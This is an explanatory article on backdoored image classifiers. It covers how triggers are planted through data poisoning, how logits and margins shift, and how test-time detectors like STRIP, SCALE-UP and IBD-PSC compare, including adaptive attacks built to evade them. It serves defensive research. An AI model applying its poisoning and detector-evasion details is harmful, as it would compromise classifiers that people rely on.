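# Logit distributions of backdoored and benign classifiers

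## Logits, margins and backdoor attacks

A classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. One trained on photographs of road signs might choose between stop signs, speed limits, yield signs and warnings. A backdoored classifier works normally unless an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or change that an attacker picked in advance. When the trigger is present, the classifier predicts the class the attacker wanted. A classifier trained without a backdoor is called a benign model.

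Accuracy on an ordinary test set rarely distinguishes a backdoored classifier from a benign one, because the test set does not contain the trigger. Researchers have therefore turned to logits, the raw scores a classifier computes for each class just before its output. The distribution of logits over inputs and classes tends to differ between backdoored and benign models, often by enough for a detector to pick up.

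### From an input to a probability

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, divide an image classifier into a backbone and a head. The backbone turns the picture into a vector of internal activations, the latent features $h$. The head, usually one linear layer, turns that vector into logits. Class $i$ has its own weight vector $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and its logit is

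$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i.$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A hypothetical road-sign network has three latent features, and all its biases are zero. Its backbone produces $h = (3, 1, 0)$ for a photograph of a stop sign.

| Class | Weights | Logit | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | (2, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.930 | 3 |
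| Speed limit | (0, 3, 4) | 3 | 0.046 | −3 |
| Yield | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 0.017 | −4 |
| Warning | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.006 | −5 |

The last column gives the margin, which is a class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes for the same input. Only the predicted class can have a positive margin.

Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential in the softmax's numerator and denominator grows by the same factor, $e^{100}$, which cancels. A network with logits 106, 103, 102 and 101 therefore gives exactly the probabilities in the table. The training loss normally depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't fix this constant, and a logit of 106 in one model need not indicate a higher probability than a logit of 6 in another. Margins don't have this problem, since the constant cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. The difference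 between two logits is also the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the stop sign's margin of 3 means that the network gives "stop" about 20 times the probability of the runner-up.

Margins still can't be compared directly between networks, because some networks produce logits on a larger scale than others. A margin of 6 could be unusually large in one network and typical in another. Doubling every logit doubles every margin without changing the predicted class, and in the example it raises the top probability from 0.930 to 0.997.

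Unlike logits, probabilities share a scale, but they flatten out near 1. If the winning class leads three tied rivals by a logit margin of 10, its probability is 0.99986. At a margin of 20, the probability is 0.999999994, which rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use. Doubling the margin therefore raises the probability by little more than one part in ten thousand. If a backdoor makes a network far more confident than is warranted, the excess will be plain in the logits but almost invisible after the softmax.

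### Planting a backdoor through the training data

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set out the procedure that most later work follows. The attacker picks a random share of the training images and stamps the trigger on copies of them. The attacker then labels the copies with the target class, which is the class that triggered inputs should receive, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. The source classes are the true classes whose images the attacker wants the model to misclassify. In one attack, the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, the source class was the stop sign and the target class was the speed limit. Ordinary training fits the same weights to both the original task and the backdoor, so the attacker adds no extra circuit to the network.

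In the BadNets experiments on handwritten digits, a buyer could not have detected the backdoor by checking accuracy on clean images. The experiments covered all 90 pairs of source and target digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and sometimes slightly below it. On triggered images, the backdoored networks failed to output the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

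In that scenario, the attacker trains the model and can change anything about the process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add some examples to the training data. In a face-recognition set of about 600,000 images, 57 pictures with a pair of sunglasses pasted on produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

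The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger, here about one image in ten thousand. Experiments on detection mostly use far higher rates. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, poisoned 500 to 2,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, depending on the trigger. That is roughly 1 to 4%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses rates of 5, 10 and 20%, and *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) draws a rate at random between 5 and 50% for each model. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) instead uses the lowest rate at which the attack still succeeds about 90% of the time. This is a harder test, because a trigger on half of the training set probably leaves a stronger trace than a trigger on one image in a hundred. Detection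 figures are therefore hard to interpret without the poisoning rate.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered source-class inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Definitions vary, and the differences matter when the rate is low. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over all test inputs, including those that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a benign model unaffected by the trigger would then score about 10%.

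Success rates also give very little information about margins, because a triggered input counts as a success whether the target class's logit exceeds the next highest by 0.1 or by 30. Chen and colleagues were stricter than most and accepted a prediction only when its probability exceeded 0.85, as a face-recognition system at a door might, but this threshold guarantees a margin of only about 1.7.

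### What the trigger does to the picture

Three formulas cover most of the triggers in this literature. Let $x$ be the clean image, $u$ the trigger pattern and $m$ a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A patch trigger overwrites part of the image:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot u.$$

A blended trigger mixes the pattern in with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

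$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha m) \odot x + \alpha m \odot u.$$

An additive trigger shifts pixel values by a fixed amount $v$, and the brackets stand for clipping the result to the permitted range:

$$\tilde{x} = [x + v]_c.$$

Pixel brightness usually ranges from 0 to 255. If a pixel starts at 100, a white patch replaces that value with 255, blending in white at $\alpha = 0.2$ gives 131, and adding 75 gives 175. Adding 75 to a pixel that started at 200 would give 255, the maximum.

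All three kinds of trigger can be small or faint. The patches that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 cover 3 by 3 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, less than 1% of it. One of their additive triggers raises a single pixel by 75. Another, a "chessboard", raises every second pixel by 3, which is too small a change to see. According to *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), a blended trigger with an opacity of 0.1 is enough for a success rate near 100%.

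A trigger can have different strengths in training and at test time. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the blended trigger, point out that an attacker has reason to keep $\alpha$ low in the training data, where somebody may look at the images, and to raise it at test time, when the success rate increases with $\alpha$. In their faintest sunglasses attack, they blended the sunglasses into the training images at $\alpha = 0.2$ and used solid sunglasses at test time. Anyone who measures logits on triggered inputs should know whether those inputs use the training strength or the test strength.

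Some attacks fit none of these formulas. WaNet (2021) warps the whole image slightly, and input-aware attacks use a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. Clean-label attacks poison only images that already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong. Attackers can also skip the training data and edit the weights of a finished model. In principle, this variety matters less to a defender who looks at logits, because every one of these attacks has to make the target logit the largest.

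### Three comparisons that are easily confused

The claim that a backdoor raises the score of the target class is ambiguous unless the baseline is specified. The road-sign network can illustrate the possible baselines. Suppose the table above describes a backdoored model whose target class is "speed limit", and the third latent feature responds to a sticker, with a value of 0 on clean signs and 2 on a sign with the sticker.

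In this model, adding the trigger sticker to a clean input raises the speed-limit logit from 3 to 11 and leaves the "stop" logit at 6, so the margin of the target class rises from −3 to 5.

Comparing the target class with the other classes in the same model requires no triggered input. Only "speed limit" has any weight on the third feature, so it can get a high score in a way that clean signs never produce. One measure of this is the maximum margin, the largest margin a class can reach over all permitted inputs, natural or not.

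The remaining comparison is between the backdoored model and a benign one on the same inputs. The benign model has the same weights, except for a 0 in place of the 4. The two models produce identical logits for the clean stop sign. For the sign with the sticker, the "speed limit" logit is 11 in the backdoored model and 3 in the benign one.

A sticker on a traffic sign can change a network's output even without a backdoor, because it covers part of the sign. Gu and colleagues measured this effect in accuracy rather than logits. A yellow square on the signs cut the average accuracy of their benign detector from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a backdoored detector, trained to give a random wrong answer when the square was present, fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The backdoor accounts for most of the second drop, but not all of it, so a benign model must be tested on the same pictures to estimate how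 much the sticker itself contributes.

Networks trained from different random starting points differ in their logits even without an attack. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* controls for this by training each backdoored model as the "twin" of a clean one, with the same architecture, settings, random seed and schedule of saved checkpoints. This isolates the effect of the poisoned data, though no defender in the field could copy the design. The study used 200 such twins per attack for one common architecture on CIFAR-10.

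### What a defender can compare

| What the defender has | Clean against triggered inputs | Target class against other classes | Backdoored against benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training set | Yes, after sorting out the triggered examples | Yes | Roughly, by retraining |
| The model and a few clean samples | Only with a reconstructed trigger | Yes | No |
| The model alone | No | Yes | No |
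| Live inputs only | Yes, but without knowing which are which | Barely | No |

A defender who has the training set is in the best position because it contains the triggered examples, though nobody has marked them. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) assumed that the defender has this set but no trusted data. They trained a network on the suspect set and split the last hidden layer's activations for each class into two clusters. In their experiments, the triggered examples almost always fell into a different cluster from the legitimate ones. As one check, they trained a new model without the suspect cluster, to serve as a makeshift benign reference, and used it to classify the examples they had left out. If it mostly assigned them to a class other than their label, they were probably poisoned.

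Most defenders don't have the training set, only a downloaded model and perhaps a small set of clean images. To compare the model's outputs on clean and triggered inputs, they also need a trigger. Many detectors reconstruct one by searching for a small change that pushes clean images into a given class. The search has to assume one of the formulas above, and a wrong assumption can make the detector miss many backdoored models. Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a detector built around patches, on CIFAR-10. It caught 93 to 97% of the models with a random-noise patch but only 37 to 57% of those with a one-pixel additive trigger. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the lower detection rate for additive triggers is what the design of Neural Cleanse would suggest.

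A defender who has only the model can only compare its classes with one another, and methods for doing this need different kinds of access to the model. Wang and colleagues search for high-margin inputs by following gradients through the entire network. Yu, Yin and colleagues feed random latent vectors to the head and read the logits, without inspecting the weights. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, inspect the weights and biases of the last layer without computing any logits.

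None of these defenders has a benign model for the same task. Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption, since a defender who had one could simply use it. The most informative comparison, between a backdoored and a benign model, is therefore largely limited to research settings.

A defender who sees only live inputs has nothing to detect until a triggered input arrives, and that input is not labeled as triggered. The usual approach is to disturb each input, for instance by overlaying other images or random noise, and check whether the prediction changes. Yu, Yin and colleagues note that such tests can mistake a model's natural uncertainty for a backdoor. If the deployed system returns full probabilities, the defender can recover margins by taking logarithms of their ratios, unless the top probability has been rounded to 1. If it returns only the predicted class, the defender cannot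 calculate margins.

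## How the scores of triggered inputs differ from those of clean inputs

A backdoored model can receive clean inputs of the target class, clean inputs of the other classes, and triggered inputs. The trigger seems to raise the target class's score by a lot or by very little, depending on which clean group is the baseline. In the backdoored road-sign network described earlier, with "speed limit" as the target class, a clean speed-limit sign might produce the latent features (1, 3, 0).

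| Input | Speed-limit logit | Largest other logit | Speed-limit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Clean speed-limit sign | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Stop sign with the sticker | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The stop sign's logits clearly differ with and without the sticker. This difference is of little help in detecting triggered inputs once the model is in use, because the network never classifies the clean stop sign as a speed limit. An input classified as "speed limit" is either a real speed-limit sign or a triggered one, and the two have similar scores. The triggered sign has a higher "speed limit" logit but a smaller margin, because the stop sign under the sticker keeps the "stop" logit at 6.

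### The rise of the target logit and the fall of the others

In their head-probing paper, Yu and colleagues write the latent features of a triggered input as $h + \delta$, where $h$ belongs to the clean version and $\delta$ is the change the trigger makes. For a linear head, the target class $t$ then leads another class $j$ by

$$z_t - z_j = \big[(w_t - w_j)\cdot h + b_t - b_j\big] + w_t\cdot\delta - w_j\cdot\delta.$$

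The bracket is the lead on the clean input, which is negative if the input comes from class $j$ and the model classifies it correctly. The term $w_t\cdot\delta$ is the rise of the target logit. If $w_j\cdot\delta$ is negative, the logit of class $j$ falls, and the target's lead grows by that amount too. (Yu and colleagues group the biases with the trigger's contribution, since an attack may alter them. They sit in the bracket here because they apply to every input.)

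In the road-sign network, $\delta$ is (0, 0, 2), so the sticker raises the speed-limit logit by 8 and leaves the other three unchanged. If the weights for "stop" were (2, 0, −2) instead of (2, 0, 0), the sticker would also lower the "stop" logit from 6 to 2, and the margin of the triggered sign would be 9 instead of 5.

The same predictions can come from a trigger that raises the target class's logit or from one that lowers the others. Subtracting 4 from every class's weight on the third feature shifts all the logits of an input equally, so the probabilities don't change. But the sticker now leaves the speed-limit logit at 3 and lowers each of the others by 8, whereas in the original network it raised the speed-limit logit and left the others unchanged.

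Under plain gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, the updates to the classes' weight vectors sum to zero. The sum of an input's logits therefore stays roughly the same throughout training, so when one logit rises a lot, the average of the others falls. Some of the "suppression" that researchers report may be only a side effect of this constraint.

Wang and colleagues measured both parts on ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Their backdoored model had a one-pixel trigger, a single source class and "deer" as its target class. Starting from random pictures, they searched for an input that made the "deer" logit as large as possible, then did the same with a benign model. The target logit was higher in the backdoored model. The logits of all the other classes were also clearly lower than in the benign model, although the search had made no attempt to push them down. Wang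 and colleagues consider this fall the more important of the two effects, because the rise alone may be too ordinary to give a backdoor away. (They trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update separately, so the cancellation need not hold exactly in their networks.)

Those pictures, however, were synthetic and represent the extreme of what the network can produce. Evidence from real triggered images comes mostly from the internal activations, one step before the logits. *UNIT* (2024) compares 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images in ResNet-18 models, each backdoored by one of eleven attacks. In these models, the neurons under study were far more active on triggered images. As a control, *UNIT* also tests a benign model on images stamped with the BadNets patch, and finds the two distributions indistinguishable. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution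 of Neural Activations* (2023) likewise reports an almost negligible difference in a clean classifier. So the shift comes from the backdoor, not just the altered pixels, at least for triggers this small. How far it moves the logits depends on the weights the head gives to those neurons.

### Do triggered inputs outscore real members of the target class?

If triggered inputs scored higher than clean ones, a detector could simply flag any input that scored too high. The most direct recent measurement comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained GoogleNet, another standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with class 4 as the target, which is again "deer" in the dataset's usual numbering. They used eight attacks, including patches, blended triggers and triggers that differ from image to image. They reported the target class's score, $w_t\cdot h$, for each group of inputs and for a group of random vectors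 fed directly to the head.

The random vectors scored far above clean inputs of other classes, and close to clean deer or triggered inputs. If both of those groups score close to the random vectors, their scores can't be very far apart. This suggests that the scores of triggered inputs overlap with those of clean deer rather than being far higher.

This evidence is still weak. Each group's value comes from one randomly chosen sample, which can't show how widely the group's scores vary, so the groups could overlap almost completely or only slightly. The score also leaves out the bias and the logits of the other nine classes, so it isn't a margin. In the road-sign example, ranking the two inputs by logit gives the opposite order from ranking them by margin.

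An attacker can also try to make the scores of triggered and clean inputs overlap. Yu and colleagues describe two such attacks. Adaptive-patch uses patches selected to keep triggered and benign latent features close together, and DRUPE reduces the distance between the two sets of features inside a pretrained encoder. The head computes logits from the latent features alone, so two inputs with nearly the same features must get nearly the same logits.

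Even partial overlap makes a plain threshold unreliable. In an invented example, suppose that real members of the target class have margins averaging 12 and triggered inputs have margins averaging 14, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the triggered inputs would also flag 73% of the real members. Raising it until it flagged only 5% of the real members would reduce the share of triggered inputs caught to 16%.

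Confidence, the probability of the predicted class, separates triggered inputs from clean ones less well than the margin does, because the softmax nearly eliminates the difference between margins of 12 and 14. The model may also assign equally high confidence to a correctly classified dog or truck, and a defender who doesn't know the target class has to apply the threshold to those inputs as well.

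### Blending in other images: STRIP

Two inputs can have similar margins that come from very different features, and a disturbance may reveal this. If a disturbance in the road-sign network halves the first two latent features but leaves the sticker's feature unchanged, the margin of the real speed-limit sign drops from 6 to 3. The margin of the stop sign with the sticker rises from 5 to 6.5, because the main competing class, "stop", loses half its support.

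STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, is the oldest of the well-known detectors to work this way. It takes an incoming image and blends it with a number of clean images, one at a time. The model classifies each blend, and STRIP computes the entropy of the resulting probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. It then averages the entropy over the blends. If the image is clean, the added pictures should confuse the model. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of about 1.5 bits. If a trigger is present and survives the blending, the model should keep predicting the target class. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.16 bits. STRIP flags images whose average entropy is unusually low.

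STRIP assumes that the trigger survives while the rest of the image does not. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *IBD-PSC*, using STRIP's official code and default settings on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. They report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate (the share of triggered inputs flagged) against the false positive rate (the share of clean inputs flagged) as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

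STRIP scored 0.931 against the BadNets patch, but only 0.453 against a blended trigger, 0.469 against the warping attack WaNet, and 0.364 against ISSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each image. A value as far below 0.5 as 0.364 means that triggered images were usually less stable than clean ones, the reverse of what STRIP assumes. That makes sense for a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, since overlaying a second image can obscure the pattern before it obscures the object. In the road-sign network, a disturbance that cut the sticker's feature from 2 to 0.5 and left the other features unchanged would turn the prediction back to "stop".

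Results for the input-aware attack agree less well with the literature. Wang and colleagues list it among the attacks that can bypass STRIP, because it has no pattern common to all images, but Hou and colleagues measured STRIP's AUROC against it at 0.962 on CIFAR-10. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the AUROC fell to 0.528, so the attack seems to bypass STRIP in some settings.

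A related detector adds a second kind of test to handle faint triggers. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, assumed a defender who sees only predicted labels and has at most 30 clean images. The detector pastes the center of the suspect image into the same place in each clean image and counts how often the classifier then predicts the suspect image's label. It also pastes the center of each clean image into the suspect image and counts how often the suspect image keeps its label. It repeats both tests with 16 sizes of center region because the defender doesn't know where the trigger is.

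Pasting works for patch triggers, but for triggers that run through the whole image, Fu and colleagues add random noise at 16 strengths and record how often the predicted label stays the same. With the WaNet attack on GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, clean inputs kept their labels less and less often as the noise grew. Triggered inputs lost theirs at first, then regained them under heavier noise. This may be because a backdoored model tends to assign badly corrupted inputs to the target class, which is the label a triggered input started with. A detector that tries one level of noise and treats stable labels as suspicious could flag clean inputs and miss triggered ones. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by learning how clean images behave at every strength and flagging inputs that deviate in either direction.

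### Multiplying the pixels: SCALE-UP

SCALE-UP, from 2023, makes altered copies of the input without using extra images. It multiplies every pixel value by each of several factors, clips the results at the maximum of 255, and has the model classify each brightened copy. The suspicion score is the share of copies that get the same label as the original input. Like Fu and colleagues' method, it needs no access to logits or weights.

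Hou and colleagues trace its main failures to the clipping of pixel values at 255. Tripling the values 0, 40, 100 and 255 gives 0, 120, 255 and 255. Black and white pixels stay the same, so a clean image made up mostly of them hardly changes, keeps its label and is mistaken for a triggered one. The opposite mistake occurs when the trigger is a white patch on a pale background. Tripling turns the background white, so the patch disappears and the label reverts.

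In the CIFAR-10 tests, SCALE-UP did much better than STRIP against ISSBA, with an AUROC of 0.942, but it still detected blended and warped triggers poorly. On the ImageNet subset, its AUROC against the input-aware attack was 0.322, again clearly below chance.

### Multiplying the parameters: IBD-PSC

Pixel values have a maximum but network parameters don't, so Hou and colleagues multiplied the parameters instead. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers. Each layer subtracts a stored mean from its inputs, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies the result by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. Their method, IBD-PSC, multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last few of these layers.

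Inflating activations inside the network can change the predicted class, because later layers still subtract means and add offsets meant for the original scale. Multiplying only the final logits by the same positive factor would not change it.

The first experiment used ResNet-18, which has 20 such layers, and three attacks with a 10% poisoning rate (BadNets, WaNet and BATT, whose trigger is a spatial transformation of the image). Hou and colleagues inflated more and more layers, starting from the last, and tracked the average probability of the class that the unmodified model had predicted. In a benign model, that probability fell at almost the same rate for clean and triggered images. In the backdoored models, it fell for clean images but stayed nearly constant for triggered ones.

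The detector built on this result has four steps:

1. Inflate the last layer, then the last two, and so on, until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a set of 100 clean images. Call the number of inflated layers $k$.
2. Keep five modified copies of the model, with the last $k$, $k+1$, up to $k+4$ layers inflated.
3. Classify the incoming image with the original model and note the predicted class $y'$.
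4. Average the probability that the five copies give to $y'$, and flag the image if the average exceeds 0.9.

With $p^{(i)}_{y'}(x)$ for the probability of class $y'$ when the last $i$ layers are inflated, the score is

$$\mathrm{PSC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=k}^{k+4} p^{(i)}_{y'}(x).$$

A theorem in the paper gives a reason why this should work. According to the theorem, if the features in a layer follow a mixture of normal distributions, a backdoored network assigns *every* input to the target class once those features are large enough. As the features grow, the network's prediction for a clean stop sign would change to "speed limit", which it already predicts for a triggered one.

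Taken literally, the theorem also predicts false positives. A real speed-limit sign is already in the target class, so its label should be as stable as a triggered sign's, and the detector should flag it. Whether this happens depends on the attack.

### Who catches what, and who gets falsely accused

Hou and colleagues ran four detectors on the same CIFAR-10 models. The fourth, TeCo (2023), degrades the image in several ways, such as blurring, and checks how consistently the model keeps the same predicted label. The entries are AUROC values.

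| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Blended pattern | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| PhysicalBA (trigger made to survive in physical scenes) | 0.884 | 0.748 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Input-aware | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| ISSBA (invisible, differs by image) | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
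| BATT (spatial transformation) | 0.449 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.999 |

IBD-PSC does best in every row, but its inventors designed and ran the comparison. Their paper reports an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP, although the seven SCALE-UP entries average 0.874, so the individual rows are a better guide than the reported average. IBD-PSC also uses more information than SCALE-UP, since it needs the full model and 100 clean images.

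An AUROC over all clean images says little about real members of the target class, because they make up only a tenth of CIFAR-10. Hou and colleagues measured false positives for them separately:

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blended pattern | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
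| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |

SCALE-UP wrongly flagged more than half of the real members of the target class under every attack tested. If the target class were "speed limit", it would flag most ordinary speed-limit signs. This is the overlap problem again, because the disturbance mostly separates inputs the model assigns to the target class from inputs it assigns elsewhere, when it was meant to separate real members from triggered inputs.

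IBD-PSC largely avoids this problem for patches but not for WaNet, where its false positive rate is 69%. That rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method works whether or not a clean image comes from the target class. The AUROC of 0.984 in the same setting does not reflect the problem.

The pattern also doesn't fully fit the theorem. WaNet behaves roughly as the theorem predicts, but under BadNets, almost all real members of the target class lose their label when the layers are inflated. Hou and colleagues found that the modified models tend to move these members toward classes that are harder to learn. They call this unexpected and leave the explanation to later work. Without an explanation, it is difficult to predict which attacks will produce false alarms of this kind.

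In the same experiments, Hou and colleagues tested a variant of IBD-PSC that checks only whether the predicted label stays the same in the modified copies, as SCALE-UP does with its brightened images. Without the scores, false positives in the other classes rose from 1.9% to 9.8% for BadNets and from 0.6% to 3.0% for ISSBA. A clean image can keep its label while the label's probability falls to 0.6, and a detector that gets only labels will miss that drop.

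Hou and colleagues also tested the detector against an attacker who had prepared for it. During training, the attacker added a penalty for misclassifying clean images when the layers are inflated, so that clean images would keep their labels as triggered ones do. The AUROC stayed above 0.97 against BadNets and BATT, but ranged from 0.819 to 0.956 against WaNet. Oddly, the lowest value came when the penalty had only 1% of the weight in the training objective, and the highest when it had half. They attribute the detector's general robustness to its first step, which usually picks different layers from those the attacker trained against. An attacker who trained against many choices of layers at once might do better.

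### Vision transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks on small images, but newer systems often use vision transformers. These split an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to share information between them. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested TeCo and SCALE-UP on three attacks on vision transformers: BadViT and TrojViT, which target small image classifiers, and BadCLIP, which targets CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text.

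| Attack | TeCo: true / false positives | SCALE-UP: true / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 78.0% / 61.9% | 88.7% / 30.7% |
| TrojViT | 55.0% / 51.8% | 85.0% / 42.0% |
| BadCLIP | 99.2% / 39.5% | 91.8% / 65.0% |

On TrojViT, TeCo performs at about chance level. SCALE-UP flags most triggered inputs, but it also flags too many clean ones to be usable in practice. In these experiments, 5% of the test inputs carried a trigger. Out of 1,000 inputs to the BadCLIP model, SCALE-UP would correctly flag 46 of the 50 triggered inputs and wrongly flag about 618 of the 950 clean ones. Choosing another threshold wouldn't fix this, since SCALE-UP's area under the curve on that model is only 0.66.

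The comparison does not include IBD-PSC, and it would need a redesign first, because standard vision transformers don't contain batch-normalization layers.

Huang and colleagues' own detector uses attention instead of output scores. A vision transformer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads (unrelated to the classification head that produces the logits). On a clean image, the heads focus on different regions. A conspicuous patch makes nearly all of them focus on the same spot, while a faint blended trigger makes some heads focus narrowly and others spread out. The detector flags an input if its measure of either pattern is more than three standard deviations above the average for 128 ordinary images. It caught every triggered input for BadCLIP, with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and 90.8% of them for TrojViT, with a false positive rate of 5.9%.

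Speed is another reason to look for alternatives to repeated classification. TeCo took between 1.8 and 4.3 seconds per image, while the attention-based detector took less than 0.02 seconds on the same models. Detectors that check whether a class label stays the same also don't work on models that output captions instead of labels.

Detectors that examine features instead of outputs can miss a backdoor in the classification head. TrojViT plants its backdoor there and leaves the image encoder untouched. BackdoorIDS, a 2026 detector that examines the encoder's latent features while masking more and more of the image, caught 93% of BadCLIP's triggered inputs but only 5% of TrojViT's. The features of a TrojViT-triggered image looked normal, and the abnormality appeared only when the head turned them into logits.

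The attention-based detector caught most TrojViT inputs because the trigger is a conspicuous patch that attracts attention whether or not anyone has tampered with the encoder. Huang and colleagues point out that the same would happen with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a model that may have no backdoor. They also concede that neither their method nor existing test-time detectors can handle a trigger that is a natural feature of unusual images rather than a crafted pattern.

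## Why training makes the trigger raise the target score

Ordinary training on poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the trigger. They argue that the trigger is easier to learn than natural features, and that it must change the scores by an unusually large amount because the image still shows another class.

### A pattern that hardly varies

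Natural features vary widely within a class. The class "bird" covers many species, and the same bird looks different from another angle or in another light. A patch trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, so the classifier may need only one internal feature to recognize it.

The trigger predicts its label perfectly. In a BadNets attack, the training set may contain the same picture of a stop sign twice, once clean with the label "stop" and once with a sticker added and the label "speed limit". A network can fit both labels only if the sticker's effect outweighs the evidence for "stop", most of which is still visible.

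A single training step in the road-sign network shows how the weights move. Suppose that the third latent feature already responds to the sticker, but no class has any weight on it yet. A clean stop sign has the features (3, 1, 0), and the copy with the sticker has (3, 1, 2). Both get a probability of 0.930 for "stop" and 0.046 for "speed limit". Under plain gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, each image changes the weight of class $i$ on feature $k$ by

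$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $y_i$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. With 20 clean stop signs and one triggered copy, the total changes, in units of $\eta$, are:

| Feature | Change in "stop" weight | Change in "speed limit" weight |
|---|---|---|
| First (the sign itself) | +1.39 | +0.08 |
| Third (the sticker) | −1.86 | +1.91 |

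On the first feature, the triggered sign adds 2.86 to the "speed limit" weight and the 20 clean signs subtract 2.78, so the changes nearly cancel. On the third feature, the clean signs have a value of 0, so only the triggered sign changes the weights.

The same step raises the target class's weight on the trigger and lowers the true class's weight. This could account for the higher target logit and the lower "stop" logit, but not for everything Wang and colleagues measured. The "yield" and "warning" weights on the third feature fall by only 0.03 and 0.01, because the network already gives those classes little probability on a stop sign. In the "deer" experiment described earlier, the attacker used a single source class, yet the logits of all the other classes were lower than in the benign model.

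Input-aware triggers differ from image to image, which seems to contradict the premise that the trigger hardly varies. Wang and colleagues reply that these triggers still share features and resemble one another inside the network. Their main evidence is indirect, since it is that their detector still catches most models backdoored with such triggers.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct support for the idea that low natural variation makes a trigger effective. It analyzes linear classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights. The data form two normally distributed classes, and the attacker shifts some points of one class in a fixed direction and relabels them. For squared loss, the paper proves that a trigger of a given size gets the most weight when it points in the direction where the data vary least. The classifier has little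 natural signal in that direction to counteract the change. The paper also reports the same tendency in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, which the proof does not cover.

### The smallest effect the trigger can have

Wang and colleagues use a simple linear model to quantify how much the trigger must change the scores. The model computes the logit of class $c$ directly from the pixels, as $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$. They assume that after training, the model assigns every training image, clean or poisoned, its label with a margin of at least $\tau$.

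Take a clean image $x_s$ from source class $s$ and an additive trigger $v$. For the clean image, the source class must lead the target class $t$ by at least $\tau$:

$$w_s\cdot x_s - w_t\cdot x_s \ge \tau.$$

For the triggered copy, which has the target label, the order must be reversed:

$$w_t\cdot(x_s+v) - w_s\cdot(x_s+v) \ge \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels every term that contains $x_s$:

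$$w_t\cdot v - w_s\cdot v \ge 2\tau.$$

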